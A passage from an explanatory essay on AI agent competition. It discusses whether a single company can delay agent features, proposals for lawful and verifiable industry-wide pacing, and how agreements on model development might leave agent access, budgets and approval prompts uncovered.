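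Real companies have more room to hold back than this. Anthropic still had Duet behind a waitlist weeks after OpenAI launched Dots, and it paused most new product features in April to work on security. Some customers also want tighter control, which is presumably why Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators more time before changing their default. So one company can hold back for weeks or months, but it is less clear that it could do so for years while its customers saw a rival's agent doing more.

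Coordinated pacing is one proposed answer. In August, Anthropic distinguished between pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the industry, which prevents a race to the bottom and requires governments to take part. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination. Anthropic wants any mechanism to be lawful, which is difficult because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell.

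It also calls for the mechanism to be verifiable. Anyone could check an agreement on the default settings of consumer products fairly easily by subscribing, but checking one on what companies' internal agents may do would require inspectors with access to the companies' systems. The calls for pacing mainly concern how fast companies develop stronger models. A slowdown would give developers more time to test each model, but unless the agreement also covered access, they could still give existing models another password, a bigger budget or fewer approval prompts.
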